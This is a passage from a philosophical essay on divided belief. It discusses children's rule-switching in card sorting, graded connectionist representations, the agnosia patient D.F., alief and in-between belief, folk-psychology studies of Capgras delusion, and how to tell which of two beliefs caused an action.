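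*When seeing is knowing* (2012) raised a further doubt about whether the usual question tests children's knowledge of the rule. A child who hears "Where do red things go?" can point to the tray with a red picture on it. Children who had failed at sorting did use the pictures this way, and they guessed when the pictures were not available. This suggests that they may never have had a lasting belief about the new rule. However, removing the pictures may also have made the question harder, because children would then have to remember which tray was which.

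### How a belief can be strong enough for one task and too weak for another

Munakata and Yerys explained their result by supposing that children can know a rule to varying degrees. After several turns at the first game, a child has a strong representation of the old rule but only a weak representation of the new one, which they have just heard. The weak representation is enough to answer an easy question, but not when the old rule leads to a different answer.

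The idea comes from connectionist models, which are networks of simple units that pass activity to one another through connections of different strengths. Munakata and McClelland (2003), in *Connectionist models of development*, explain that a representation in such a network is a pattern of activity. The pattern's strength depends on how many units contribute to it, how active they are, and how much random noise there is. The connections change gradually as the network learns, so a new rule can get stronger by degrees.

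A simple calculation shows how this could produce the children's behaviour. Let n be the strength with which the new rule pushes a child towards the red tray, and let o be the strength with which the old rule pushes the child towards the truck tray. To turn these strengths into a probability, we can use the logistic function, which Munakata and McClelland describe as the one most often used in neural networks to set how active a unit is:

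P(red tray) = 1 / (1 + e^−(n − o)).

The numbers in the table are invented. The old rule has a strength of 4 whenever a truck is mentioned or shown, and has no effect otherwise. The new rule's strength starts at 2 and later rises to 6.

| Task in the colour game | Chance of choosing the red tray when n = 2 | Chance when n = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Say where red things go | 0.88 | Over 0.99 |
| Say where the red truck goes | 0.12 | 0.88 |
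| Sort a red truck | 0.12 | 0.88 |

When n is 2, the child usually answers the easy question correctly but sorts the card wrongly, although the new rule is equally strong in both tasks. The child doesn't need separate beliefs for speaking and sorting. Because the harder question brings in the old rule, it gives the same result as sorting, which is what Munakata and Yerys found.

The calculation also shows why a child's behaviour might be unreliable during learning. When both rules have a strength of 4, the child has a 0.5 chance of choosing each tray, so a small distraction could change the choice. Munakata and McClelland similarly expect random variation to matter most when a network is close to the boundary between two ways of responding.

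On this account, the strength of a representation is how much it affects what the child does next, which is different from the child's credence, or how likely the child thinks it is to be true. A child might be completely sure that the experimenter has announced the colour game and still have a representation of the colour rule that is too weak to overcome the old one. Lewis's credence that the street ran east-west was high when he was on the street. If graded strength explains why he used that belief there, it is because being on the street strengthened the representation rather than because it gave him evidence.

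Graded representations can blend instead of competing. Munakata and McClelland describe a network that learns facts about plants and animals, including that a pine tree has no leaves. Early in training, the network does not distinguish between kinds of thing, and its output for "a pine tree has leaves" settles at about 0.45, the proportion of all the things in its training that have leaves. As it starts to distinguish plants from animals, the output rises to about 0.65, because most of the plants have leaves. The output falls only when the network learns to treat pines differently. Until then, what it has learned about other things, such as roses and fish, affects its output for pines. The same blending could occur in card sorting, but the child's behaviour would not show it, because the child has to choose one tray.

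Kirkham and colleagues think the children's difficulty comes from trouble shifting attention rather than from a weak representation. In their view, a three-year-old who has thought of a card as a truck can't stop thinking of it as a truck and see it as a red thing. Munakata and Yerys's result fits both explanations, because the harder question also gets the child to think about a truck and so would cause the same difficulty. Other psychologists think young children don't yet understand that they can describe one object in two ways.

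Each side has accused the other of arguing in a circle. If the only evidence that a rule is weak is that the child fails to follow it, its weakness doesn't explain the failure. Norby made the same complaint about active fragments. Supporters of the attention account have offered a testable prediction, that three-year-olds should succeed at the second game if the first one didn't require them to ignore the features that now matter. A graded-strength theorist could make similar predictions about how the amount of practice children have with each rule affects their performance. More practice with the old rule should make sorting harder without affecting how well children answer the easy question.

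### The patient who could post a card

The patient with visual agnosia whom Elga and Rayo discuss, who could post a card through a slot but couldn't report the slot's angle, is known as D.F. Carbon monoxide had damaged her brain. After testing her in 1991, Goodale, Milner and their colleagues concluded that one brain pathway supports conscious recognition of objects and another, largely intact in D.F., guides movements towards them.

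A graded-strength explanation is less convincing for D.F. than for the card-sorting task, though her results may look like the same pattern in reverse, with the action right and the answer wrong. Posting a card requires quite precise information about the slot's angle, and D.F. couldn't use that information even for a simple judgement about the angle. The damage to one particular pathway also explains her results, whichever task is harder.

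She also probably didn't have two conflicting beliefs. She couldn't tell the slot's angle, and whatever she said about it was close to a guess, so she wasn't convinced that it was at some other angle. At most, one body of information guided her hand while she had no belief about the angle.

The information that guided her hand may not be a belief either. Someone with a belief about the angle of a slot should be able to describe the slot, draw it, choose a card that will fit it, or lie about it. D.F. could use her information for little besides reaching, even when she wanted to do something else with it. Elga and Rayo's rule of thumb is to credit people with a belief only if they have enough of the dispositions that usually go with it, and D.F. doesn't seem to have enough.

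Psychologists also disagree about how D.F. managed some of her movements. Schenk (2012) reported that her ability to grasp objects of different sizes disappeared when she could no longer touch them at the end of the movement, and suggested that she had been using touch to make up for her poor vision. Goodale and his colleagues rejected this explanation. As in the dispute over the pictures on the children's trays, an apparent gap between knowing and doing may depend on a cue that was available in one task and missing from the other.

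### Belief, memory, habit and skill

These experiments study different kinds of state, and it isn't obvious that they are all beliefs. The firefighters' answers are perhaps the clearest expressions of belief. The firefighters were experienced, they understood the subject and considered their answers, and a fire crew would presumably act on their predictions. A dog's salivation, by contrast, doesn't seem to depend on what the dog wants. Beliefs guide actions only together with desires, so salivating at a bell is poor evidence of how they do so, even if what the dog has learned is a belief.

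The students who judged scientific statements are harder to classify. When a student quickly answers that air has no weight, the answer might express a belief left over from childhood, but it might also come from a memory of how air feels or a habit of using "weight" for things that are heavy to lift. A student who would take the answer back a second later seems to have made a slip while believing that air has weight.

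The lessons in Shtulman and Young's study give some support to this view. Beliefs normally respond to evidence, and the students' answers changed after seven minutes of teaching. But the delay did not shrink any more in the subject they had studied than in the other one, and science professors still show it after years of study. The cause of the delay seems largely unaffected by evidence, which makes it look more like what Gendler calls an alief. Bendaña and Mandelbaum could answer that it is a belief stored in a fragment that the lesson didn't reach, but they would then need to explain why it didn't, since the lesson directly corrected the mistake.

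An experimenter could separate beliefs from habits more directly by changing what people want. The experimenter could ask the firefighters where a crew should stand to be safe, or ask them to mislead a rival team about where a fire was heading. If a belief about back burns guided the firefighters, they would send their own crew away from the uphill side and tell their rivals that the fire was going downhill. If they had only got into the habit of answering "uphill" when they heard "back burn", their answers would not change so sensibly with their goals. The same test would work on three-year-olds who wanted to trick a puppet into losing the colour game, if they were old enough to understand the trick.

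## What should we say such a person believes?

Someone could know how Lewis would point, walk and answer everywhere in Princeton and still not know whether to say that he believes Nassau Street runs east-west. Philosophers have proposed several rules for working out what a divided person believes, and the rules give different answers about Lewis.

The table compares four of them, on the assumption that Lewis uses a whole picture of the town in each place, so on the train he would say the street runs north-south.

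| Lewis believes something if | The street runs east-west | The railroad runs north-south | They are parallel | All three are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one fragment includes or implies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Every fragment includes or implies it | No | No | Yes | No |
| The fragment he is using includes or implies it | Yes on the street, no on the train | No on the street, yes on the train | Yes in both places | No in both places |
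| He has enough of the dispositions typical of believing it | Not clearly yes or no | Not clearly yes or no | Yes | No |

### Any fragment or every fragment

The any-fragment rule was Lewis's main proposal. Elga and Rayo quote Stalnaker relying on the same rule, that an agent believes P if "some one of the belief states the agent is in" entails P. They add that Lewis later tentatively suggested a similar rule for knowledge. Under the any-fragment rule, Lewis believes that Nassau Street runs east-west and also that it doesn't, but not the contradiction that it both does and doesn't.

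We normally expect people who believe two things to believe that both are true, but under the any-fragment rule they may not. Lewis wanted an account of what is true according to someone's beliefs to include everything the person explicitly holds and some of what follows from it, without letting one inconsistency make everything true. He doubted that any useful and intuitive account could do all this and also keep the ordinary rules for "and" and "or".

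The every-fragment rule leaves out the compass beliefs that Lewis remembered having, but it keeps the ordinary rule for "and". If every fragment includes two beliefs, every fragment also implies that both are true. Lewis said that the every-fragment rule would also preserve the rule for "or", on which "A or B" is true according to someone's beliefs only if A is or B is. This seems to be a slip. Both of his fragments imply that the street runs either east-west or north-south, but neither direction follows from both fragments. The slip does little harm, because anyone can believe that a tossed coin landed heads or tails without having a view about which.

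Both rules give too much weight to a single fragment. If we treat each row of Jack's access table as a fragment, the every-fragment rule implies that he doesn't believe Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, just because he can't produce her name when someone asks who lives there. The any-fragment rule implies that D.F. believes a slot is diagonal just because she can post a card through it. Elga and Rayo, who reject the any-fragment rule, think the relation between a person's beliefs and their access table is "too complex and messy" for any simple principle.

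### Belief relative to a situation

We could instead say what someone believes relative to each situation. Elga and Rayo imagine giving Jack two sentences to complete, one missing Beatrice Ogden's apartment number and the other missing her name. He can fill in only the number. If he simply believed that she lives in 23-H, he should be able to fill in both blanks, and if he didn't believe it, he should be able to fill in neither. We can explain this by saying that he believes it relative to being asked for the number, but not relative to being asked for the name.

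This kind of answer is the most useful for predicting what Lewis will do, because it includes the information about place that the any-fragment rule leaves out. But it depends on a situation, which people who ask what Lewis believes don't usually mention. While he eats lunch at home, he is neither on the street nor on the train, so we can only list what he believes relative to each. Often, though, the reason for asking makes the situation clear, as when a visitor on Nassau Street is about to ask him for directions.

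### In-between belief

Elga and Rayo take from Schwitzgebel their rule of thumb that a believer needs enough of the typical dispositions. Schwitzgebel builds on the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who held that someone who believes the ice is dangerously thin will tend to say so, skate warily, warn other skaters, shudder and imagine accidents. A skater could have only some of these tendencies, and there is no exact point at which a skater has enough of them. Schwitzgebel concludes that "believes" is a vague word, like "tall". Saying that a man is five foot eleven is more informative than insisting that he is or isn't tall.

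Schwitzgebel calls the unclear cases in-between belief. He thinks we should describe such a person's dispositions in more detail instead of saying that the person has or lacks the belief. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, he presents his theory as what Rudolf Carnap called an explication, a slightly altered version of a familiar but confused idea that is meant to be clearer and more useful. The theory is phenomenal because it counts dispositions to have certain feelings along with dispositions to act and reason.

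His main example is Juliet, a white philosophy professor who argues that all races are equally intelligent. She has studied the evidence, finds the case for equality compelling, and defends it sincerely and often. But when she looks around a new class, the black students never seem bright to her. An insightful comment surprises her more if a black student makes it, and this affects how she grades and leads discussions. On a hiring committee, she needs more evidence to be convinced that a black applicant is intelligent than she does for a white one. Juliet may know all this about herself and try to correct it, for example by interpreting black students' comments generously, but she sometimes ends up being condescending.

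Schwitzgebel allows a yes-or-no answer when only some of a person's dispositions matter. If we want to know which side Juliet will take in a debate, we can say she believes the races are equally intelligent. If one black student is advising another about whether to take Juliet's class, the student can fairly say she doesn't believe it. Only a careful, general description of what she believes has to avoid both answers.

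In-between belief differs from being unsure, since Juliet has no doubts when she argues for equality. Schwitzgebel thinks a single number is often inadequate to describe such a person's belief, because people can fall short of a typical believer in many ways.

Lewis also has only some of the dispositions of someone who believes that Nassau Street runs east-west, though his dispositions divide more neatly than Juliet's. We might get a definite answer about him by asking about a shorter period. In the discussion below his blog post *Against Intellectualism about Belief* (2021), Schwitzgebel considers Antonio, who is full of faith in church on Sunday but lapses into "implicit atheism" on Monday. He says that Antonio believes in God on Sunday but is an in-between case over the longer period. The shorter period gives a definite answer here because Antonio's dispositions change between the two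 days. If Stalnaker is right that a person can have both fragments all the time, Lewis's dispositions don't change when he boards the train. Even while he is on Nassau Street, he is disposed to give the opposite answer if asked on the train, so he may be an in-between case at every moment.

Other philosophers attribute a definite belief to Juliet. On Schwitzgebel's reading, Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler are committed to saying that she believes the races are equal, and David Hunter to saying that she believes they are not. Rowbottom would say that she shifts between the two beliefs. Brie Gertler's view implies that Juliet believes both, as does the any-fragment rule.

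### Dispositions or stored representations

Representationalists say that to believe something is to have a stored mental representation of it that plays the right role. They object that Schwitzgebel lists what Juliet tends to do and feel without explaining it. Mandelbaum, who treats fragments as separate stores, can offer an explanation. Juliet may store an egalitarian belief in one fragment, which she uses when she speaks and plans, and a racist belief in another, which produces her quick reactions. On this account she has both beliefs, and nothing in her mind is halfway between believing and not believing. We hesitate over what to say about her because everyday talk of belief is too simple.

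Representationalists also doubt that a disposition can cause an action by itself. A fragile glass doesn't break until something hits it, and Juliet's disposition to be surprised needs a mental event to set it off. If that event is the activation of a stored representation, the representation seems to explain her surprise, rather than the disposition.

A dispositionalist could reply that hearing the student's comment triggers the surprise, just as a blow makes a glass break. The glass's fragility is still part of the explanation, since a steel cup would have survived the same blow. Owens (2014) argues, against Ryle, that we can give causal explanations by ascribing dispositions. Owens thinks that in everyday talk about the mind, we describe a person's dispositions as a whole rather than compare the person with a separate stereotype for each belief.

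This shows that dispositions can explain something, but not much. If we say that Juliet undervalued an essay because she is disposed to undervalue black students' work, we learn that it wasn't a fluke and that she will probably do it again, but not what happened in her mind as she read. The representationalist at least makes a claim about that, and the claim could be false. If Juliet has a stored belief that black students are less intelligent, she should be able to combine it with other beliefs and draw conclusions that nobody has taught her. We wouldn't expect this if she had only learned a few associations between faces and feelings.

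The same idea helps representationalists answer a standard objection, that people believe too many things to have stored them all. Anyone who knows that there are eight planets seems to believe that there are fewer than 127, even if the thought has never occurred to them. Representationalists can reply that people infer this when asked, and should therefore take slightly longer to agree to it than to agree that there are eight. But then they have to say that, strictly speaking, most people don't believe it until they have inferred it, which seems odd for something so obvious.

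Even if Juliet has a stored representation of racial inequality, it may not count as a belief. Schwitzgebel points out that a representation has to play the right role in the person's mind, and that it may play only part of that role. Juliet's would influence her surprise and her grading but not what she says, what she concludes on reflection or which policies she supports. A representationalist also has to decide how much of the role is enough. If we found the representation, we would understand much better why Juliet undervalues the essay, but we still wouldn't know whether to say without qualification that she believes the races are unequal.

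### Sincere judgment or conduct

Some philosophers think that Juliet's sincere judgments determine what she believes. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, calls this view intellectualism. He cites Saul Kripke's principle that normal English speakers believe whatever they sincerely assent to after reflection. L. Jonathan Cohen similarly defined belief as a disposition to feel that something is true when one considers it, whether or not one is willing to act accordingly.

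Intellectualism fits the common idea that people have special authority about their own beliefs. Juliet can find out what she judges about race by thinking about race. If her belief depended on all her reactions, she would have to study her own grading to learn what she believes, and a colleague might know better than she does. Marley-Payne rejects intellectualism, but in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* he describes another motive for it, which is that beliefs are intelligent states and only the states involved in speech and conscious thought seem sophisticated enough to qualify.

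Zimmerman supports intellectualism by appealing to how we criticise people. Suppose someone absent-mindedly takes rubbish to the place where the basket used to be. It would be silly to call this person ignorant or to argue that the basket has moved, as we might with someone who believed it was still there. Schwitzgebel agrees that arguing with the person is mostly out of place, but he thinks our criticism is more mixed than Zimmerman suggests. When Ben drives towards the closed bridge, we can say he stupidly thought it was still open, and we can remind him of the email. We can praise Juliet for how well she assesses the research on intelligence, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions.

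Schwitzgebel's case for conduct rests on another example. Daniel, a graduate student, says passionately that low-paid workers deserve at least as much respect as lawyers and professors. He tips generously and tries to be nice to waiters, but he has to force it and often sounds condescending. He listens more respectfully to people who look well off. He hardly notices when a well-dressed man interrupts a shop assistant serving a shabby customer, but he finds it rude when the roles are reversed. He could lecture a housekeeper about the evils of class prejudice in a way that disrespects her.

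Schwitzgebel thinks that ordinary usage leaves us free to decide how to describe Daniel, so he doesn't claim to have discovered that Daniel lacks the belief. He thinks we should choose the use of "belief" that serves us best. Since the word is important in philosophy, he would keep it for what matters most, which he takes to be how people generally act, react and think. He gives three reasons. This use expresses what we value, because it is easier to say admirable things than to live by them. It keeps philosophers' attention on people's whole lives instead of on what they would say. And it discourages complacency, since Daniel would have to look at how he treats waiters before congratulating himself on what he believes about them.

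Schwitzgebel suggests the word "judgment" for the more intellectual side of Daniel. In his terms, Daniel judges that low-paid workers deserve equal respect but only partly believes it. An intellectualist could instead say that Daniel believes it but doesn't live by it, and could criticize him just as harshly. So Schwitzgebel's argument depends on a guess about the effects of the choice of words. He admits that the evidence on how best to confront people about prejudice is unclear, and that Daniel might respond better to someone who granted that he believes workers deserve equal respect and then pointed out his behaviour.

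Schwitzgebel also explains why both sides can seem right. We ascribe beliefs partly to report what people would say and partly to predict and explain what they do. What people say and do usually match. Someone who believes that a class starts at two will say so and, if they want to attend, turn up at two. But Daniel's behavior doesn't match what he says. When he tells a friend what he believes, he is reporting his opinion, and it would be confusing to add a list of his reactions to waiters. When two cleaners say behind his back that he doesn't think people like them deserve much respect, they are predicting how he will treat them, and they are right.

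This dispute doesn't help much with Lewis's case, because his words and actions agree wherever he is. Kripke's principle would attribute both compass beliefs to him as long as he reflected on only one picture of the town at a time.

### Alief

If Juliet believes that the races are equal, something other than belief must explain her biased reactions. Gendler calls it an alief. Elga and Rayo describe one of Gendler's examples, a traveller who leaves home without her wallet and borrows money from a friend. When the friend hands her the cash, she reaches without thinking for her wallet to put it in.

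Asking for the loan makes sense only because the traveller knows the wallet is at home, whereas reaching for the wallet would make sense only if she had it with her. Elga and Rayo note that a simple access table can represent both actions, with one row for working out how to get money and another for putting it away. But the table represents both in the same way, while Gendler thinks they differ in kind. The traveller asked for the loan in response to her evidence about the wallet, then reached for the wallet in spite of the evidence she had just used.

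According to Schwitzgebel, Gendler argues that belief belongs to the part of our mental lives that responds to evidence and argument, while habits, automatic reactions and associations we can't control don't respond in the same way. On this view, the traveller believes throughout that the wallet is at home, but she also has an alief that links having cash in her hand with putting it in her wallet. Similarly, Juliet has egalitarian beliefs and racist aliefs. More evidence about intelligence won't rid her of those aliefs, because she already has the evidence and accepts it.

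Mandelbaum and other critics reply that many of these states have propositional content and enter into inference. To have propositional content is to represent something as being the case, and so to be capable of being true or false. A mere association between two ideas has no such content and plays no such role in inference. If I associate salt with pepper, I don't represent anything as true of salt, and nothing follows from the association.

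The wallet example does little to support the critics. After thousands of purchases, cash in the traveller's hand might trigger the reaching without any representation of where the wallet is. Juliet's bias is harder to explain this way, because her reaction to an application depends on what is in it. Strong evidence can convince her that a black applicant is intelligent, but she needs more of it than she would for a white applicant. We should expect this of someone who starts with a low opinion of black applicants' intelligence and revises it as evidence comes in. A defender of alief could answer that a bad feeling makes her discount the evidence, even if she has no opinion about how intelligent black applicants are. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether she also draws new conclusions that follow from the opinion but have nothing to do with the feeling.

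The argument from evidence has another weakness. Some states that don't respond to evidence still seem to be beliefs. People cling to flattering beliefs about themselves, and religious and political convictions can survive strong arguments. If we counted only states that give way to contrary evidence as beliefs, people would have many fewer beliefs than we think. Gendler's test works best if we ask whether a state responds to evidence at all, rather than whether it responds as it should, but by that test Juliet's bias might count as a belief. Schwitzgebel thinks a rational argument for equality, presented at the right moment, could perhaps interfere with one of her racist reactions.

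Gendler's distinction helps with a person who has a considered opinion and a contrary reflex, but not with Lewis, who had two considered opinions.

### How people ordinarily ascribe beliefs

Several of these arguments rely on claims about how people ordinarily talk. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri tested some of those claims in *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (2014), using stories about Capgras syndrome, a delusion in which a patient says that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Patients often go on living with the supposed impostor and don't call the police. Many philosophers have concluded that the delusion isn't a belief, or isn't a normal one, even though an American psychiatric manual defined delusions as false beliefs that people keep despite the evidence.

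In the first of five online experiments, 121 people in the United States read about Don, who starts telling people after a brain injury that his wife Katherine is an impostor. In one version he still eats with her, goes to the cinema with her and sleeps in the same bed. In the other he refuses to do any of this. Between 90% and 100% of each group said that Don believed or thought that Katherine was an impostor, and his behaviour made no significant difference to their answers.

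The second experiment had 202 participants, or about 25 in each of eight groups. Don treated Katherine as his wife in every version, but he called her an impostor either once or every day. Each participant rated one statement about him on a scale from −3 for strong disagreement to 3 for strong agreement. The table shows the average ratings.

| Statement | Don says it once | Don says it every day |
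|---|---|---|
| Don believes that Katherine is an impostor | −0.76 | 1.54 |
| Don thinks that Katherine is an impostor | 0.19 | 1.50 |
| Don believes that Katherine is his wife | 0.88 | −0.35 |
| Don thinks that Katherine is his wife | 1.40 | 0.68 |

When Don repeated his claim every day, people were much more willing to say that he believed it, even though he still shared meals and a bed with Katherine. They also tended to agree both that he thought she was an impostor and that he thought she was his wife. When the wording was "believes" instead of "thinks", they agreed only that he believed she was an impostor. People may use "thinks" more loosely, in a way closer to the any-fragment rule, and keep "believes" for something more settled.

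Each participant in the second experiment rated only one statement, so the results could have come from two groups that each had a consistent view of Don. In a third experiment, 55 people rated both statements. Those who rated what he "thinks" again agreed on average with both, with mean ratings of 1.63 for "impostor" and 0.70 for "wife". Rose and colleagues conclude that the same individuals ascribe contradictory attitudes to Don. Averages alone can't establish that, since some participants may have agreed strongly only that he thought she was an impostor, and others only that he thought she was his wife.

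People may have said "believes" only because they had no better word, so Rose and colleagues gave 137 people a choice. When the options were that Don thinks, at least on some level, that Katherine is an impostor or that he is just imagining it, 90% chose "thinks". When the options were that he "actually believes" it or "just imagines" it, a smaller majority, 63%, chose "believes".

In the last experiment, 120 participants read about a man who tells his boss that the boss is a foreign spy. The man had either a delusional disorder or a passion for mystery novels. On a seven-point scale, average agreement that the deluded man believed his claim rose from 3.53 if he said it once to 5.43 if he said it every day. For the lover of mystery novels, it rose only from 3.37 to 4.27, close to the middle of the scale. Repetition therefore made participants more willing to say the man believed his claim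 in both cases, but it didn't always convince them. They may have suspected that the novel reader was joking.

Rose, Machery and colleagues used Don's story in a larger study across 22 countries and 17 languages, published as *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief*. They analysed answers from 5,554 people who had understood the story. When Don avoided Katherine, 91% said he believed she was an impostor, and when he went on living with her as before, 80% did. In the second version, Iranian participants were about evenly divided, and a group in Guangzhou, China, said he believed it only slightly more often than chance.

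Rose, Machery and colleagues propose that people look first at what a person sincerely says, and consider other behaviour only if the person has said nothing or may not be sincere. They suggest that this principle might be universal, though they accept that a minority may not follow it. If everyone followed it, Don's behaviour should have made no difference, but it reduced the proportion who ascribed the belief by 11 percentage points overall and by 34 points in Guangzhou. The first American experiment was probably too small to detect an 11-point difference reliably.

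These studies are good evidence against the claim that people refuse to ascribe a belief when someone's behaviour doesn't fit it. They are weaker evidence on whether people generally give more weight to what someone says than to what he does, because Don's behaviour doesn't clearly contradict what he says. A man could think that an impostor had replaced his wife and still eat with the impostor because he was lonely, confused or fond of her. One real patient called his father's supposed impostor a nice guy. Juliet's reactions are harder to reconcile with what she says, but Rose, Machery and colleagues leave cases of implicit racism like hers to future research.

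The studies also can't show that in-between belief is a mistake. The international study let participants answer only that Don believed it or that he didn't, so those who thought the truth was more complicated couldn't say so. And Schwitzgebel is recommending a way to use the word "belief", which he could still recommend even if most people used the word differently. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri say they don't mean to dispute proposals of that kind.

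The results do affect the rule of thumb that Elga and Rayo borrow from Schwitzgebel, because the rule refers to the dispositions that ordinary people regard as characteristic of a belief. If ordinary people regard sincere, repeated assertion as the most characteristic of these, then anyone who applies the rule should give assertion extra weight. Juliet often and sincerely asserts that the races are equal, so she would then come closer to believing it than Schwitzgebel suggests.

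None of these experiments asked about someone like Lewis, whose sincere statements would conflict. If people consult only what he says, they should ascribe both compass beliefs to him, in line with the any-fragment rule. An experimenter could test this by describing to participants how he answers on the street and on the train, then asking whether he believes that Nassau Street runs east-west. The possible answers would need to include "it depends where he is" as well as "yes" and "no".

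## When two beliefs would each have led to the same action, is there a fact about which one did?

We can know exactly what someone believes and still not know which belief they acted on. A woman who believes both that the train drivers are on strike and that the line is under repair might take the bus to work because of either belief. Donald Davidson points out in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963, included in *Essays on Actions and Events*, 2001) that someone can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason.

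For Davidson, a reason for an action consists of a desire or other favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, and a belief that the action is of that kind. Suppose a man wants to lose weight, thinks that exercise will help, and exercises. He may still be exercising only because a friend dared him to. So if we say that he exercised because he wanted to lose weight, we are saying more than that he had this desire and belief and exercised. Davidson thought that we are also making a claim about causes.

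Many philosophers at the time, influenced by Wittgenstein's later work, disagreed. They held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern. Davidson agreed that reasons do this, but thought it didn't explain what makes it true that someone acted because of a reason. He discussed A. I. Melden's example of a driver who is approaching a turn, knows that he ought to signal, knows that he can do so by raising his arm, and raises his arm. All of this fits the pattern of signalling, but the driver might only have been waving to a friend, so having a reason to raise his arm doesn't make it the reason he raised it.

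The legal philosophers Hart and Honoré objected to treating reasons as causes because causes imply general laws, whereas someone who gives in to a threat today might not do so if it happened again. Davidson replied that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows will break which windows. Some law has to cover the cause and its effect, but it may describe them in terms of physics or neurology rather than reasons. So a belief could have caused a woman to go to her office on Tuesday even if she would stay home on Wednesday with the same belief.

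### Alice's two reasons

The standard example comes from *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (William Ramsey, Stich and Garon, 1990). Alice wants to send some e-mails and believes she can do so from her office. She also wants to talk to her research assistant and believes he will be there. She goes to the office.

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense allows that either pair of belief and desire, or both, might have caused Alice to go, and treats this as an empirical question. They suppose that she went because she wanted to talk to her assistant, and that her desire to send e-mail had no effect, though it might have led her to go if she hadn't wanted to talk to him. When the philosopher Frances Egan retold the story in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* (1995), she reversed the roles of the two desires without changing anything Alice visibly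 did.

Alice's two reasons involve different desires as well as different beliefs, but Ramsey and colleagues also describe a case in which only the beliefs differ. A butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel has closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, and he infers that the butler is lying. He might have inferred this from his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both. Even if he has known for months that the hotel is closed, he may not have used that belief here. Ramsey and colleagues say that, on the common-sense view, there is usually a definite answer about which belief a person used.

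This assumes that beliefs are functionally discrete, meaning that people can gain and lose them one at a time, and that one belief can help cause something while another has no effect. For example, Henry might wake from a nap having forgotten only that his car keys are in the refrigerator. Frances Egan doubts that beliefs come and go quite so separately. If Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also forgets that he unplugged something and that nobody can call him. But this doesn't affect Alice's case much, since she could stop believing that her assistant was at the office without changing her mind about the e-mail.

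Some models of memory show what could make it true that one belief, rather than the other, led to the action. In a semantic network, each stored proposition has its own node, linked to the concepts it involves, and a question causes activation to spread along the links. A search might find its answer without activating the proposition that cats have paws. If Alice's memory worked like this, we could ask which nodes became active before she left home. Ramsey and colleagues contrast this with a network that stores all its information together, where they think it makes no sense to ask which stored proposition played a role.

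### Would she have gone anyway?

An obvious way to test whether a belief guided Alice is to ask whether she would have gone to the office without it. If she hadn't believed that her assistant was there, she would still have gone to send her e-mails. If she hadn't believed that she could send e-mail from there, she would still have gone to see her assistant. The test therefore implies that neither belief guided her. But she would have stayed at home if she had held neither, so at least one of them must have mattered.

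To see what has gone wrong, suppose the trip itself lowers Alice's utility by 5 units. If talking to her assistant would add 4 and sending the e-mails would add 3, neither alone would justify the trip, but together they add 7, so she goes. This is joint causation, in which both beliefs contribute and neither would have been enough alone. The test works here, because she would have stayed at home if either belief had been missing.

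Now suppose that the conversation is worth 8 and the e-mails are worth 6, so that either would justify the trip. If Alice considers both before deciding, her trip is overdetermined, meaning that both beliefs contribute although either would have been enough. But she might think of her assistant, see that the trip is worth making and put on her coat before she thinks of the e-mails. Philosophers call this preemption. The belief about the e-mails would have led her to the office if the belief about her assistant had not done so first.

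| What happens | Without the belief about the assistant | Without the belief about e-mail | Beliefs that guided her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint causation | She stays at home | She stays at home | Both |
| Overdetermination | She goes | She goes | Both |
| Preemption by the assistant | She goes | She goes | Only the one about the assistant |

The test can't distinguish overdetermination from preemption, and it gives the wrong answer about the assistant in both.

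The test can distinguish the two beliefs if we ask about the particular trip that Alice made, but it then counts too many beliefs. Suppose she left at nine because she thought of her assistant. Without that belief, she might not have left until ten, when she would have remembered her e-mails, and that would have been a different trip. But if she also thought it was raining, she might have walked faster and taken an umbrella. She wouldn't have made exactly the same trip without that belief either, although it guided only how she went to the office and isn't why she went.

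### What Alice says and does

We could also ask Alice. Davidson thought people usually know their reasons without evidence but can be wrong, especially when they have two reasons and like one better than the other. His example is someone who poisons Charles, wanting both to save him pain and to have him out of the way. The poisoner may sincerely but wrongly believe that he acted out of mercy. Alice has no such motive for deceiving herself, so her answer would be fairly good evidence. She might still give a reason that occurred to her only after she had set off.

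What she does at the office is weaker evidence. If she goes straight to her assistant's desk, talks to him and goes home without sending any e-mails, she probably didn't come to send them. But if she does both, the order is little evidence of why she came. She may have come to see her assistant and turned on the computer first only because he was on the phone.

We may learn more from the timing of Alice's decision. Davidson pointed out that although a belief is a lasting state, noticing or remembering something is an event. Melden's driver signals the moment he notices the turn. Similarly, if Alice has known all week that she has e-mails to send, but gets up as soon as someone mentions that her assistant is in today, that news probably prompted her to go.

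New information during the trip can also help show which belief led Alice to go, but it can prompt her to think of a reason she didn't have before. Suppose she hears on the way that her assistant has gone home, and she keeps going. Her e-mails may have been part of her plan from the start, or she may have thought of them only when she needed another reason to go. We would learn more if she heard the news just as her bus was about to leave and had to decide quickly. If she had both reasons in mind, we would expect her to get on. If she was thinking only about her assistant, she may let the bus go and remember a minute later that she needed to send her e-mails.

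A better test is to ask what she would have done if her two beliefs had given her reasons to go to different places. Suppose she had believed from the beginning that her assistant was at the library, while she could still send e-mail only from her office. She would have gone to the library if she was acting only on her belief about him, and to the office, as before, if she was acting only on her belief about e-mail. If she had considered both, she would probably have planned two trips, since each would be worth the effort.

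This version works better than asking what she would have done without the belief. Without her reason to see her assistant, she might think of the e-mails instead. If he were in the library, she would still have the same reason to see him, so she wouldn't need another.

The same approach works for the woman at the bus stop, whose only relevant desire is to get to work on time. Suppose she had believed that the strike included bus drivers. If her belief about the strike guided her, she would have called a taxi. If only her belief about the repairs did, she would have gone to the bus stop and perhaps felt foolish when she remembered the strike. The change turns a same-action case into a conflict case, where her action is evidence of which belief guided her. But we usually have to guess what someone would have done, and our guess may depend on what we already think was on their mind.

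### Changing one belief and nothing else

Some philosophers and statisticians define a cause as something that, if we intervened to change it without otherwise interfering, would change the effect. Capraru applies this idea in *Why are people often rational?* to an example in which Carol and Steve are both in Chicago. Each gives Amelie a reason to go, but she goes only to meet Carol. Capraru says that if we removed her reason to meet Carol and left everything else alone, she would not go.

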